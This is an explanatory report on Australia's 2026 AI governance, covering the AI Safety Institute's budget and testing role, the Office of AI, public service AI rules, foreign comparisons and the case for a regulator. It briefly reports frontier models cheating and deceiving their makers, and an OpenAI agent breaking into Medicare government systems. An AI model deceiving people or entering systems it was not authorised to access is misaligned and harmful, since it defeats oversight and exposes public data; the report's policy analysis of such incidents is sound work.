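The institute tests new models and applications, helps regulators and agencies respond to AI harms, and works on international rules, according to its *About us* page. It employs its own technical specialists and works with the Australian Signals Directorate and the national science agency, CSIRO. It has memorandums of understanding with companies that develop the most advanced models. The National AI Centre, in the same department, turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses.

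Australia has joined foreign institutes in testing how well models work in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud. Rowland and colleagues wrote that by 20 July 2026 the Australian institute had begun safety tests of frontier systems. It had also started research with CSIRO, including on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). It had finished a project with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, on the risks that arise when several AI agents interact.

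Charlton described the institute as "a national testing capability" in a speech at the University of Sydney, given the same week as Albanese's. He warned that powerful models were already cheating and deceiving in ways their creators had not intended. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) called the speech the most detailed public account yet of the institute's work, but wanted the government to be more ambitious.

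### The argument over its budget

The institute has $29.9 million over four years, including $3.5 million in 2025–26. At Senate estimates in June 2026, independent senator David Pocock asked why it would get so much less than its counterparts in Britain and Canada. Britain's institute has $120 million a year and Canada's has $50 million over five years, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*.

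Australia's funding averages about $7.5 million a year, fairly close to Canada's $10 million, and that average includes a partial first year. If the remaining $26.4 million is spread evenly, the institute will have $8.8 million in each of the next three years. Britain's yearly funding is about 16 times Australia's average, though its population is only two and a half times as large. These comparisons are rough because Dudley-Nicholson gave all the figures in dollars without stating the currency.

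Pocock also asked why the government had not publicly announced the appointment of Kate Conroy as the institute's general manager for AI governance. Conroy had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. Pocock told the hearing that the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI and its effects on democracy, society and jobs.

Ayres called the funding a "substantial investment" and said the institute would "get stronger and better over time". More staff were on the way. He said the institute would stay in the Industry department as an adviser, not a regulator. He compared it with the British and Canadian institutes, which also began inside departments, although Britain has decided to move its own to the centre of government.

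His answer on independence was reasonable, since a team can give frank advice from inside a department. His answer on money was weaker. Testing frontier models requires scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, and Australia pays much the same prices for both as Britain does. The institute can reduce the cost by sharing tests with its partners, but then it depends partly on what they choose to test.

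### From invited tester to compulsory examiner

In June the institute's role was advisory. Under the safety standards that Albanese announced in November, frontier AI companies would have to let the institute evaluate their models or risk a penalty from the planned regulator, Information Age reported.

Ayres's distinction between advice and regulation would formally remain, because the institute would test models and leave penalties to the regulator. But the regulator could use the institute's findings as evidence for a penalty. A company that now shares a model voluntarily, under a memorandum, might be more guarded if a bad result could cost it money. It would also have a reason to challenge the institute's methods, so the tests would have to withstand scrutiny from lawyers as well as researchers.

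It is unclear whether the institute will receive more money for this. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified people were in the government's plan. The question applies to the institute, which was still recruiting in June.

### The consumer safety priorities

In the July media release that set up the Office of AI, Albanese and the two industry ministers also promised to outline AI consumer safety priorities "in coming weeks". The six ministers' joint release followed five days later and named a lead minister for each priority.

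| Priority | What the government undertook to do | Lead minister |
|---|---|---|
| Digital duty of care | Legislate a duty on AI companies to design for safety and deal with potential harm early | Communications |
| Privacy | Consult on a second round of reforms to personal data law | Attorney-General |
| Safety at work | Pursue the subject through a forum of government, employers and unions | Employment and Workplace Relations |
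| Consumer law | Examine options on surveillance pricing and on AI agents that buy things for people | Assistant Minister for Productivity and Competition |
| Automated decisions | Develop a framework for federal agencies | Attorney-General |

Surveillance pricing means using data about a shopper to decide what price to show them. Only the first item is a promise to legislate. The ministers undertook to consult on, examine or develop most of the others, and they set no deadlines.

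Ayres exaggerated when he said in a radio interview that the announcement identified five areas "that haven't been highlighted previously in public discussion". The government had consulted on a digital duty of care between late 2025 and early 2026, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, and Albanese had mentioned it in his speech a few days before the interview. The joint release more accurately described the priorities as building on "ongoing efforts".

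Ayres leads none of the five, although he is responsible for the institute. When the radio host asked whether consumer law needed updating, he said Andrew Leigh would be working through that. The ministers described the priorities as "whole-of-government", but they did not mention the Office of AI or say who would coordinate the five pieces of work. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, welcomed the government's renewed energy but questioned whether the plan was coherent.

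If an AI agent used a teenager's private messages to recommend a product and then bought it for her, the communications minister's duty of care, the Attorney-General's privacy reforms and Leigh's consumer law options could all apply. If the three teams responsible for these work separately, the company behind the agent might face three different definitions of an AI agent, or each team might assume that another is handling the problem. The Office of AI's mandate is broad enough for it to look for such problems, but no minister has publicly given it that task.

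### The link between the office and the institute

The two bodies have not made public any committee, memorandum or staff-sharing arrangement that connects them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has announced that the institute signed a memorandum with Britain's AI Security Institute on sharing information and good testing practice. Two parts of the same government may not need such a document, because their officials can meet, but without one it is harder for outsiders to know what each body is expected to do for the other.

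They have worked together at least once, on the review of the OpenAI incident. PM&C did not name the office in the terms of reference, but the list of contributors included it by the time the government released the recommendations in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government has not published the full report or said what each agency contributed.

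The planned safety standards should make the office and the institute work more closely together. The office is helping to design a law under which the institute would test models, and it would struggle to do that well without asking the institute which tests are possible, how long they take and what access a company would have to provide.

The institute's and the office's jobs also overlap. Dudley-Nicholson's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* reports that Ayres announced the institute as the body responsible for coordinating the national response to emerging AI technologies. The institute still describes itself as supporting "a coordinated and coherent approach" to AI harms across portfolios. Eight months after Ayres announced the institute, Albanese gave the office the broader task of bringing ministers' AI work together.

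It would make sense for the institute to supply technical evidence and for the office to help ministers agree on a response. If a test showed that a new model could break into computer networks without human help, the institute would explain the result. The Signals Directorate and Home Affairs would deal with the immediate threat, and the office would ask whether the draft law covered it. Nothing published commits them to work this way, and it is unclear who would decide whether to warn the public.

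Incident reporting has the same problem. OpenAI learned in August that its agent had entered government systems in June, but it did not tell the government until mid-September, when it emailed a public inbox. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits and look at ways to protect companies that disclose incidents and near misses.

A deadline will help only if companies know whom to tell. Albanese has proposed that they notify "the government", which could mean the new regulator, the institute, the Signals Directorate or the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The regulator would want evidence of a breach, the institute would want to know why the model misbehaved, and the cyber agencies would want to stop the attack. With a single place to report and a rule for passing the information on, a company could make one call instead of four, and no agency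 would have to assume that another had passed the report on.

The review asked the Attorney-General's Department, together with the Federal Police and Home Affairs, to examine a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". It would apply to a company whose model caused harm if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Deciding which steps are reasonable will require technical advice, and the institute is the obvious source.

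### The public service's AI plan

Finance Minister Katy Gallagher announced a separate AI plan for the Australian Public Service on 12 November 2025, three weeks before the National AI Plan. It covers how public servants use AI in their work, from drafting documents to delivering services. The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a brief for Senate estimates in May, puts the plan's funding at $225.2 million over four years from 2025–26.

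| Purpose | Agency | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI platform and the GovAI Chat assistant | Finance and the Digital Transformation Agency | $166.4 million over three years |
| AI Delivery and Enablement | Finance | $28.9 million over four years |
| Training and workforce planning | Public Service Commission and the Digital Transformation Agency | $22.1 million over four years |
| Oversight, including an AI Review Committee | Digital Transformation Agency | $7.7 million over four years |

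Almost three-quarters of the money is for software. GovAI gives agencies access to approved models through one government connection, so they do not each have to negotiate their own contracts. GovAI Chat is an assistant for public servants, similar to commercial chatbots but hosted in Australia with government security controls. Finance began a trial for up to 5,000 people on 28 April 2026 and planned a second stage for up to 20,000.

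AI Delivery and Enablement is the Department of Finance division in charge of carrying out the plan. It opened on 12 January 2026, with Paul Hubbard as acting head, according to the department's brief for the February hearings. Its staff look for uses of AI that could spread across government and try to remove common obstacles to them. Its $28.9 million in funding is nearly as much as the AI Safety Institute's whole budget over the same number of years.

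The plan has 15 initiatives. Finance leads seven of them, the Digital Transformation Agency four and the Public Service Commission two, and the other two have joint leaders. By May the agencies had marked five as completed, including the policy updates, the shared connection to AI models and a new cloud policy. The Prime Minister's department helped write the plan but leads none of the initiatives.

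### The Digital Transformation Agency's rules

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) sets the policy that federal agencies must follow when they use AI. It updated the policy in December 2025 and published a tool for assessing the effects of a proposed system. Agencies have until April 2027 to meet the last of the mandatory requirements. The DTA has also written model contract clauses for buying AI, and it planned extra controls for autonomous agents that would keep a human accountable for the agents' actions.

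For the riskiest uses, it was setting up an AI Review Committee of experts from across the public service, which was due to meet first in late June 2026. The committee's advice is not binding, so an agency could use AI in a sensitive decision despite the committee's objections. Publishing the advice would make that harder, but the department did not mention publication in either of its briefs.

Home Affairs oversees protective security across government and has its own security rules. Its guidance lets public servants use public chatbots only with information classified no higher than "official", the lowest level for routine government work. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* on frontier AI warns of a "vulnerability storm", in which AI makes old and poorly maintained systems more dangerous to keep. An agency therefore has to consult at least two sets of rules before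 it buys an AI system.

### Chief AI officers

Under the plan, each core federal agency had to appoint a chief AI officer by 30 June 2026. The officers are existing senior staff who encourage colleagues to use AI and help them use it well. They work alongside AI accountable officials, whom agencies had already appointed to oversee risk. GovAI's *A new leadership role for a new era of public service* describes the chief AI officer's role as "driving culture, opportunity, and strategic adoption".

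Two of the 106 agencies missed the deadline, according to Information Age (2026). One was the Inspector-General of Taxation, which expected to report its appointment later in July and is now on GovAI's list. The other was the National Environmental Protection Agency, which came into existence only on 1 July and was not on the list when GovAI last updated it.

Most agencies left the appointment late. On 22 May, only 37 of the core agencies had told Finance of an appointment. Across all types of government body, the total rose from 56 in mid-June to 113 by 29 June. Corporate government bodies, such as the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, could choose whether to make an appointment, and 18 of the 74 had done so. No government-owned company had reported an appointment.

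The near-perfect result shows that agencies can complete paperwork on time, but it is weak evidence of leadership because the officers did not need technical expertise and do not appear to receive extra pay. Gallagher had told a Senate hearing in May that AI leadership was "patchy" and that agencies should treat the job as seriously as that of a chief information officer. A better test will be whether, in a year's time, the officers can name something their agency does differently.

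Having two officials is meant to separate promoting AI from managing its risks, but smaller agencies may give both jobs to one person. IP Australia, which handles patents and trade marks, did so to keep the two responsibilities together. Finance told people who hold both jobs to manage the tension between being "both advocate and guardian", which is difficult when the same person has to propose a project and then decide whether it is too risky.

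Finance and the Digital Transformation Agency also have overlapping roles. Finance committed to bringing the chief AI officers together and supporting them. The Digital Transformation Agency was due to start meeting them earlier in 2026 but had not done so by July, although it had met the accountable officials. If Finance talks mainly to the chief AI officers, who advocate for AI, and the Digital Transformation Agency mainly to the accountable officials, who guard against its risks, each may get an incomplete account of an agency's use of AI.

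### Where the office could be useful to the public service

The government has not published any record of a formal link between the Office of AI and the public service plan, such as a committee seat, a memorandum or shared staff. The Prime Minister's department has a chief AI officer, but so do more than a hundred other agencies.

The office would add little to most of the plan, such as decisions about training modules or chatbot licences, and its small staff have a bill to prepare. The case for involving it is stronger where the rules for government and the rules for companies overlap.

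Agencies' responsibilities overlap most clearly in automated decisions. The Attorney-General is developing a framework for these decisions as one of the consumer safety priorities, and the Digital Transformation Agency already has a policy on AI in government. If Services Australia wanted a model to sort applications for a payment, it would need to assess the system under the Digital Transformation Agency's policy, meet Home Affairs' security requirements and follow the Attorney-General's framework once it exists. Finance's contract clauses would bind the supplier. If a frontier company developed the model, the planned standards would apply to that company.

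If that system wrongly turned people away, the agency could blame the model and the developer could blame the way the agency used it. Even if the institute had tested the model, its results would be of limited use unless they reached the official who approved the project. Finance is designing a central register where agencies can share completed security and impact assessments. The institute's test results would also belong there, though Finance did not mention them when it described the register in May.

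The government also has a conflict of interest to manage, because it is a customer of companies whose models the institute is to test and whose conduct a new regulator is to police. GovAI offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and in April 2026 Ayres signed memorandums with Anthropic and Microsoft that include support for the public service plan. This is not unusual, since governments also buy medicines and aircraft from companies they regulate. But an agency that has built its services around one company's model has an interest in that model passing the institute's tests, and the government has not said which agency would order the others to stop using a model that failed.

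## Other designs: Britain, Canada, the United States and proposals for an Australian regulator

Other governments were also moving AI policy closer to their leaders. On 24 July 2026, nine days after Albanese announced the Office of AI, Britain launched an AI Taskforce at the centre of government. Canada had put a senior AI official beside its Cabinet two years earlier, and by October 2026 President Donald Trump had a task force of senior officials reporting to him. None of these bodies is a regulator. Many Australian researchers wanted a regulator, and in November the Australian government agreed to create one, at least for the most advanced models.

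### Britain's AI Taskforce

Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs the British taskforce and reports directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The British government wrote in a press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would lead the taskforce and attend Cabinet. The taskforce itself reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant. It sits in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, with First Secretary of State Louise Haigh.

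Vallance and Narayan could both claim to be in charge. If Vallance wanted hospitals to adopt a diagnostic system quickly and Narayan wanted more testing first, either could take the argument to Burnham. But Fergus Hanson, the head of Australia's Office of AI, appears to be much less close to his Prime Minister than either of them is to Burnham.

The taskforce has a wider job than the Australian office. It directs and carries out the government's AI strategy and leads the adoption of AI across the public sector. In Australia, the Industry department wrote the national plan, while the Department of Finance and the Digital Transformation Agency run most of the public service's AI program. But Burnham's government did not ask the taskforce to prepare a bill, which is the Office of AI's main task.

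The British government compared the AI Taskforce with the Vaccine Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic, which it described as "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister". The comparison is flattering, because the vaccine team had billions of pounds to spend and a product that was easy to count. The government did not announce a budget for the AI Taskforce, and its goal, to "transform public services", is much harder to measure.

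Responsibility for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is also moving to the Prime Minister's new office. This will bring its specialists closer to the people who decide what to do about a dangerous model, but also to a team whose purpose is to spread AI through the economy and which may not welcome a bad test result. Australia has the same problem, because its own AI Safety Institute remains in the Industry department, which also promotes AI.

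Britain's reorganisation also caused disruption. The institute's former department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, no longer exists, and the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, moved to the culture department, the technology news site The Stack reported. Angela Hilton, who used to work at the digital service, pointed out that its staff had belonged to three departments in three years. She said that changing operating models "takes time, costs money and massively impacts delivery". Albanese left existing agencies where they were, so Australia avoided this disruption but kept the overlaps between them.

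Britain set up its Office for Artificial Intelligence in 2018 as a joint unit of two line departments. The unit later became part of an AI policy directorate in the science and technology department, according to the government's web page *Office for Artificial Intelligence*. That department no longer exists either, and British AI policy has moved from a joint unit to a line department to the centre of government in about eight years. Like the British office, Australia's has no Act to protect it, and a future prime minister could merge it into the Industry department just as easily.

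### Canada's deputy secretary and AI minister

The closest match to the Office of AI is in Canada. In July 2024 Mark Schaan became deputy secretary to the cabinet for artificial intelligence in the Privy Council Office, the public service body that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Like the Prime Minister's department in Australia, the Privy Council Office is separate from the leader's political staff.

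Hemmadi (2024) explained in *Innovation department’s top AI official elevated to new role in Privy Council* that many of the Privy Council Office's deputy secretaries look after the machinery of government. But the governing Liberals had added others for subjects that involve many departments, such as clean growth and emergency preparedness. Schaan's appointment added AI to those subjects.

Schaan came from the innovation department, Canada's counterpart to Australia's Industry department, where he had run much of its domestic and international AI work. He had handled Bill C-27, which contained a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. He therefore knew the policy and the people in the line department before he had to coordinate them, which helped because he would have to rely on persuasion.

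The bill still lapsed in January 2025, six months after Schaan's move, when the government ended the parliamentary session during a leadership crisis unrelated to AI. Australia's standards also have to get through Parliament, including a Senate in which Labor has no majority, and good preparation by the Office of AI cannot guarantee that they will pass.

Canada added a minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation in May 2025, when Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon. Unlike a deputy secretary, a minister can take a proposal to Cabinet and answer for it in parliament. In Australia, Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton do some of this, but Ayres is also responsible for manufacturing and science, and neither controls copyright or energy.

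A dedicated Australian minister would make it easier to know whom to blame for a delay, but would still need the Attorney-General's agreement to change copyright law and Chris Bowen's to change energy policy. Albanese can press both of them harder than a junior colleague could, which is an argument for keeping the work in his department.

### The White House task force

Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that advises on the government's AI strategy, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. The name follows a September 2026 executive order that required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

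Three other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who oversees military research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who heads the agency that manages the federal workforce. They report directly to the president and his chief of staff. Their job includes coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure.

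The task force's members already run parts of the government. If the task force decided that federal agencies should hire more AI specialists, Kupor could start changing the hiring rules the next day. Hanson would have to persuade another agency to act. But the task force does not gain its members' legal powers. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against a company only under the laws it already enforces.

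The drawback is that the members have other work. Clayton oversees the American intelligence agencies as well as AI coordination. His predecessor as Trump's main AI adviser, David Sacks, was also part-time and left in March 2026 after serving the 130 days he was allowed. A unit of permanent public servants is less likely to stop working when one person leaves.

A strong central team also needs people to work with in each agency. In October, GovCIO Media listed the chief AI officer as "unknown" at six of the American agencies it checked, including the Justice Department and Homeland Security. Australia did better on this narrow point, since almost every core agency met its June deadline.

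### The four bodies compared

| | Australia: Office of AI | Britain: AI Taskforce | Canada: deputy secretary for AI | United States: Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Privy Council Office | White House |
| Head | Fergus Hanson, an official | Patrick Vallance as chair; Kanishka Narayan, a minister, leads it | Mark Schaan, an official appointed in 2024 | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence |
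| Staff | Two senior officials listed by early August 2026; no total published | No figure announced | No figure in the 2024 report of the appointment | Senior officials with other jobs; no figure for support staff |
| Budget | No figure published | No figure announced | No figure in the 2024 report of the appointment | No figure announced |
| Powers | Coordinates and advises; no legal powers of its own | Directs and carries out strategy; no new legal powers announced | Manages AI policy across departments; no new legal powers announced | Advises the president; members keep their own agencies' powers |

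The gaps in the table make it impossible to tell whether the Australian office is underfunded compared with the others, but the difference in seniority is clearer. Britain has a minister who attends Cabinet, and the American task force includes the country's intelligence chief. Australia's equivalent is a public servant whose rank the government has not made clear.

Hanson has the advantage of a definite task. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told the office to help design and legislate a standard, and in 2027 it will be clear whether there is a bill. The British and American teams have much broader aims, so it will be harder to tell if they have failed.

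The European Union's AI Office has enforcement powers because the EU passed its AI Act before the office had to enforce it, whereas Australia created its office first and is now writing the law. Matulionyte (2026), in *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?*, describes the EU office's job as coordinating the Act and protecting people from AI's risks. Under the Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that develop general-purpose models and fine them, and the AI Office does this work for the Commission.

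### The case for a regulator

Many researchers welcomed the Office of AI in July but asked for something stronger. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance specialist at the University of Sydney, thought the Prime Minister's department was the right place for it because responsibility for AI was scattered. But she told the Science Media Centre that the office would need "speed, genuine expertise, teeth, and adaptability". She used "teeth" to mean enforceable requirements, and consequences when systems fail.

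Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist, thought the office's value would depend on whether it had clear authority and could hold agencies and companies accountable, according to the University of Sydney's *Experts respond to PM's 'AI in Australia's interest' address* (2026). His colleague there, Eduardo Velloso, gave a good reason for wanting this. He said that organisations produced close to 100 sets of principles for ethical AI around 2018 and 2019, which often conflicted and had no means of enforcement. A company might promise both transparency and privacy, for example, but explaining a decision can reveal the personal data behind it. Somebody has to decide which promise comes first, and a company that decides for itself will usually choose the one that costs less.

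A separate regulator is a better answer to Johnson and Zomaya than giving the Office of AI the power to fine companies. The office has to attract AI training to Australia, and it would be awkward for Hanson's staff to negotiate with a developer about a new investment while deciding whether to penalise it.

The government reached the same conclusion in November, after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics website. The Associated Press reported that the planned regulator would enforce standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that it could impose "significant" penalties. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles presented independent assessment of models as a way to improve security while allowing innovation.

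Who the rules cover matters as much as the penalties. The July standards applied to data centres and training, so a company could have avoided most of them by keeping its computers overseas. The November rules would depend on whether a company sells to Australians. Daniel Angus, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, had argued for this approach in July, telling the Science Media Centre that companies adapt their products to Australian law even when those products are made elsewhere.

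### How large a penalty

Olivia Shen, a national security and AI expert, suggested using the digital duty of care bill as a guide to fines for AI companies. That bill would let the government fine social media companies up to $109.2 million. A smaller penalty for AI companies would look like "a slap on the wrist", she said in The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), a report from the news agency AAP. A much larger one might discourage investment while Australia was trying to attract it.

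The same report compared the Australian maximum of $109.2 million with the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's global revenue. The EU limit is higher for any company with annual revenue above $2.73 billion. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $2 billion under the EU law. The Australian maximum would be about 0.2 per cent of its revenue, which is unlikely to change a decision about releasing an important model.

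Shen also warned that AI companies could abandon a small market like Australia more easily than they could abandon Europe. The risk depends on what a company would lose by leaving. OpenAI might lose little by delaying a product for Australians, but a company with a long lease on a Queensland data centre would find it harder to leave.

A percentage of revenue would suit this law better than a fixed amount, because the companies it covers differ so much in size. It would also avoid crippling a small Australian developer that crossed the threshold for a frontier model. But the government has avoided that formula for social media, and it may not want to treat AI companies more harshly.

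### What an AI Act would add

A regulator for frontier companies would have a much narrower scope than the law Ed Husic wanted. Husic was industry minister until 2025, and during his term the Industry department consulted on ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, including testing, human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions. One option for putting them into law was a single AI Act, which would have covered many organisations that use AI as well as the companies that make it.

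For example, a woman whose job application is automatically rejected may never know that software read it. Discrimination law protects her, but she has to suspect a problem before she can complain. The guardrails would have required the employer to tell her about the AI and give her a way to contest the result. The November standards would help her only if the problem came from a frontier model whose developer had broken the rules.

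Ali Reza Alaei of Southern Cross University proposed a similar approach in July, with stronger oversight of high-impact uses and more freedom for the rest. Brendan Walker-Munro, a law lecturer at the same university, told the Science Media Centre that using generative AI to develop a biological weapon "might not be illegal under Australian law". That claim is too broad, because a 1976 Act already makes it a crime to develop one. But his comparison with someone who owns all the parts of an unassembled machine gun suggests a plausible gap, since a prosecutor may struggle to show that only gathering instructions and designs amounts to starting to develop a weapon.

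In the National AI Plan, the government replied mainly that existing laws cover most harms and that specialist regulators know their own fields. This argument is convincing for medical devices, where a regulator already tests products before doctors use them. It is less convincing for the job applicant, because no specialist regulator checks recruitment software before employers buy it.

Husic gave a different explanation for the government's choice. "We blinked in the face of Donald Trump," he told the investigative program Four Corners, according to ABC News (2026), and he accused the government of putting AI regulation in the "too hard" basket. He said Trump and Elon Musk were already attacking Australia over its social media laws, and ministers had decided to avoid another fight. Ayres denied that the Trump administration had anything to do with it and said the government was prepared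 to regulate big technology companies.

Ayres has a fair point, since the government went ahead with its social media ban for children despite American objections. But a government that defies such objections once may still decide not to do so again. Husic had inside knowledge of the early debate, but he lost his place in the ministry before colleagues dropped his proposal, so his account is weaker evidence of why they did so.

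Commentators disagreed about how much Albanese's July announcement changed the government's approach. Maiden (2026), in *Is Albo’s AI plan smart or more of his fakery?*, called Albanese's conversion "extraordinary" because the previous year's plan had neither an AI Act nor mandatory guardrails. White & Case, in its *Australian AI Update*, also saw a reversal, from voluntary standards to purpose-built regulation. Matulionyte thought Australia was still avoiding hard regulation and relying on softer standards and coordination.

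Albanese had promised legal obligations, so "softer standards" was a poor description of the data-centre rules. Matulionyte was more accurate about the rest of the economy, because even after November the government had not proposed general duties for the banks, employers and hospitals that use AI.

### Who said "doomed to failure"

Husic was also the Labor MP whose "doomed to failure" remark SBS News quoted in its headline about the July plan. He made the remark on Sky News on 14 July, the day before Albanese's speech. Readers of the headline could think he was condemning the whole plan or the new office.

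Husic said that giving big technology companies a social licence, meaning public acceptance of what they do, was a path "sadly doomed to failure", according to FBC News' *'Getting this right'* (2026). He said governments had tried self-regulation for a couple of decades and it had not worked. None of his quoted remarks dealt with the Office of AI or with coordinating policy.

He gave competition as the reason, saying that "none of these firms will go one out from the other" to introduce guardrails. If one company spends six months making a model safer and its rivals do not, it loses customers to them. A company might therefore want stricter rules but refuse to adopt them alone. A law that binds every company removes that disadvantage, provided the regulator enforces it equally.

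Albanese also used the phrase "social licence" the next day, but he argued that the government could set its terms. His compulsory rules for data centres partly addressed Husic's criticism. They did not cover unsafe models, so that part of his criticism remained valid until the government proposed the November standards.

### More bureaucracy and lost investment

Critics on the right had the opposite worry. The day after the speech, Liberal MP Andrew Hastie discussed Albanese's plans in a Sydney radio interview, which 2GB published as *'We will miss out'* (2026). In MacroBusiness' *Albo introduces Dept of Government Dept to kill AI* (2026), commentator David Llewellyn-Smith mocked the office as a "Department of Government Department" and accused Canberra of killing the economy.

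Australia already had an AI Safety Institute, a National AI Centre and several departments with a role in coordination. Each new body has to hold meetings and ask the others for information, and a company may have to explain the same project several times.

But the Office of AI is a poor example of red tape, because it does not approve anything. A company that wants to train a frontier model in Australia already needs approvals from several state and local bodies. Under the government's plans, it may also have to deal with the Clean Energy Regulator, the AI Safety Institute, the new safety regulator and some form of copyright scheme. The office will save the company time if it persuades the bodies involved to share definitions and forms. If it fails, Llewellyn-Smith's complaint about red tape will be stronger in 2027 than it was in 2026, though the burden will come mainly from the new rules.

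Liberal senator James Paterson argued against delay, saying in remarks quoted by Maiden that countries that secure their own AI will gain "a strategic and military edge" as well as commercial advantages. He suspected that authoritarian states would encourage opposition to AI in rival countries. Paterson was talking about the speed of the rollout and did not criticise the office. His argument would support quicker approvals, which Albanese also promised, but not letting companies release models without security checks, because a stolen or compromised model would give away the advantage he wants.

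The government answered fears of lost investment by arguing that clear rules would attract companies. On the day of the speech, de Silva, Shteyman and Ikonomou reported in *New rules for AI as critics lash 'energy vampires'* that Albanese had pledged to keep Australia attractive to investors while making new energy obligations law. Anthropic's later plan to lease part of a Queensland data-centre hub is modest evidence for the government's argument, but the company made that decision before anyone knew what the law would require.

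Anton van den Hengel, chief scientist of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, wanted more public funding for universities and local companies. He agreed that Australia should be more than a warehouse for foreign models, but told the Science Media Centre that regulating data centres would not achieve this. "Setting the terms of someone else's technology isn't sovereignty, it's tenancy," he said. His post at a research institute gives him an obvious interest in that funding, but he is right that a coordinating office cannot replace it.

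### Charlton's claim that the two go together

Charlton argues that the government does not have to choose between investment and safety. "We'll succeed in both or succeed in neither," he told Middleton. In his view, investment depends on safety and public confidence.

His best evidence comes from data centres. Hours before Albanese's speech, New York began a one-year moratorium on new ones, as Matulionyte noted, and some Australians were calling for the same. Residents who fear higher power bills can press a council or a state government to stop a project, and a company that ignores them may lose far more than a new wind farm would have cost.

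His claim is weaker for the models themselves. Middleton writes that Australians use AI widely even though research consistently finds that most of them do not trust it. Companies have therefore found plenty of customers without first winning public confidence. They can also offer Australians a chatbot that runs on a computer in Texas without a Sydney council's permission.

The EU's experience also counts against him. Developers complained that its AI Act slowed their work, and in 2026 the European Commission introduced amendments to weaken some requirements and postponed some deadlines. European officials evidently believed they were giving up some protection for more innovation. The Australian government will face similar decisions, such as how long the AI Safety Institute may take to test a model before release. A six-week test might find more problems than a two-week test, but it would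 keep Australian businesses waiting four weeks longer.

### Parliament's joint committee

Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, with members from both major parties. It took evidence from companies, unions and researchers while the Office of AI was consulting on the standards.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the committee in early October. He apologised again for the Medicare breach and said staff could now stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't. He also said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). His support should make that part of the law easier to pass, but OpenAI risked little by offering it because nobody had yet proposed a deadline or a fine.

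The committee sent early advice to Albanese on 12 October. It recommended that the government:

- place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents
- give security agencies early access to new models, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia
- review the protections around its own data immediately
- review copyright settings, because companies were training models overseas on Australian work without paying for it

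The first idea was bolder than the government's later plan for outside evaluation. An expert working inside OpenAI might have heard about the June breach months before the company reported it. But the expert would need legal protection and a clear duty to report to the Australian government, and an American company might refuse to admit someone with that duty.

The proposed condition on training would not have covered the agent that entered the Medicare site, because OpenAI was not training its models in Australia. The government's November standards would avoid this gap, because they would apply to frontier companies that operate in Australia, wherever they train.

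Some outsiders thought the committee had been too gentle with its witnesses. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Guardian that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. Brookes (2026) reports in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that when Walsh appeared on 21 October, the deputy chair, Liberal senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh had not sent the committee those questions himself. Darcie Newland asked in The Point's *AI Select Committee* whether the inquiry was providing scrutiny or a corporate sales pitch.

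Duniam's complaint was understandable, but members of parliament should not need a witness to write their questions. A committee that questions the world's largest AI companies needs its own technical staff. The committee's October advice was still tougher on the companies than its critics might have expected. Duniam called for copyright holders to control their material and be compensated for its use, so the Coalition was not simply asking for fewer rules.

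The committee ended its inquiry with a final report on 24 November. Dynamic Business reported that its recommendations covered payments for artists and a new safety regulator. Albanese had announced a safety regulator two weeks earlier. Unless the government accepts the committee's proposal for a permanent committee to succeed it, senators will have to put most of their questions about the Office of AI to officials at estimates hearings.
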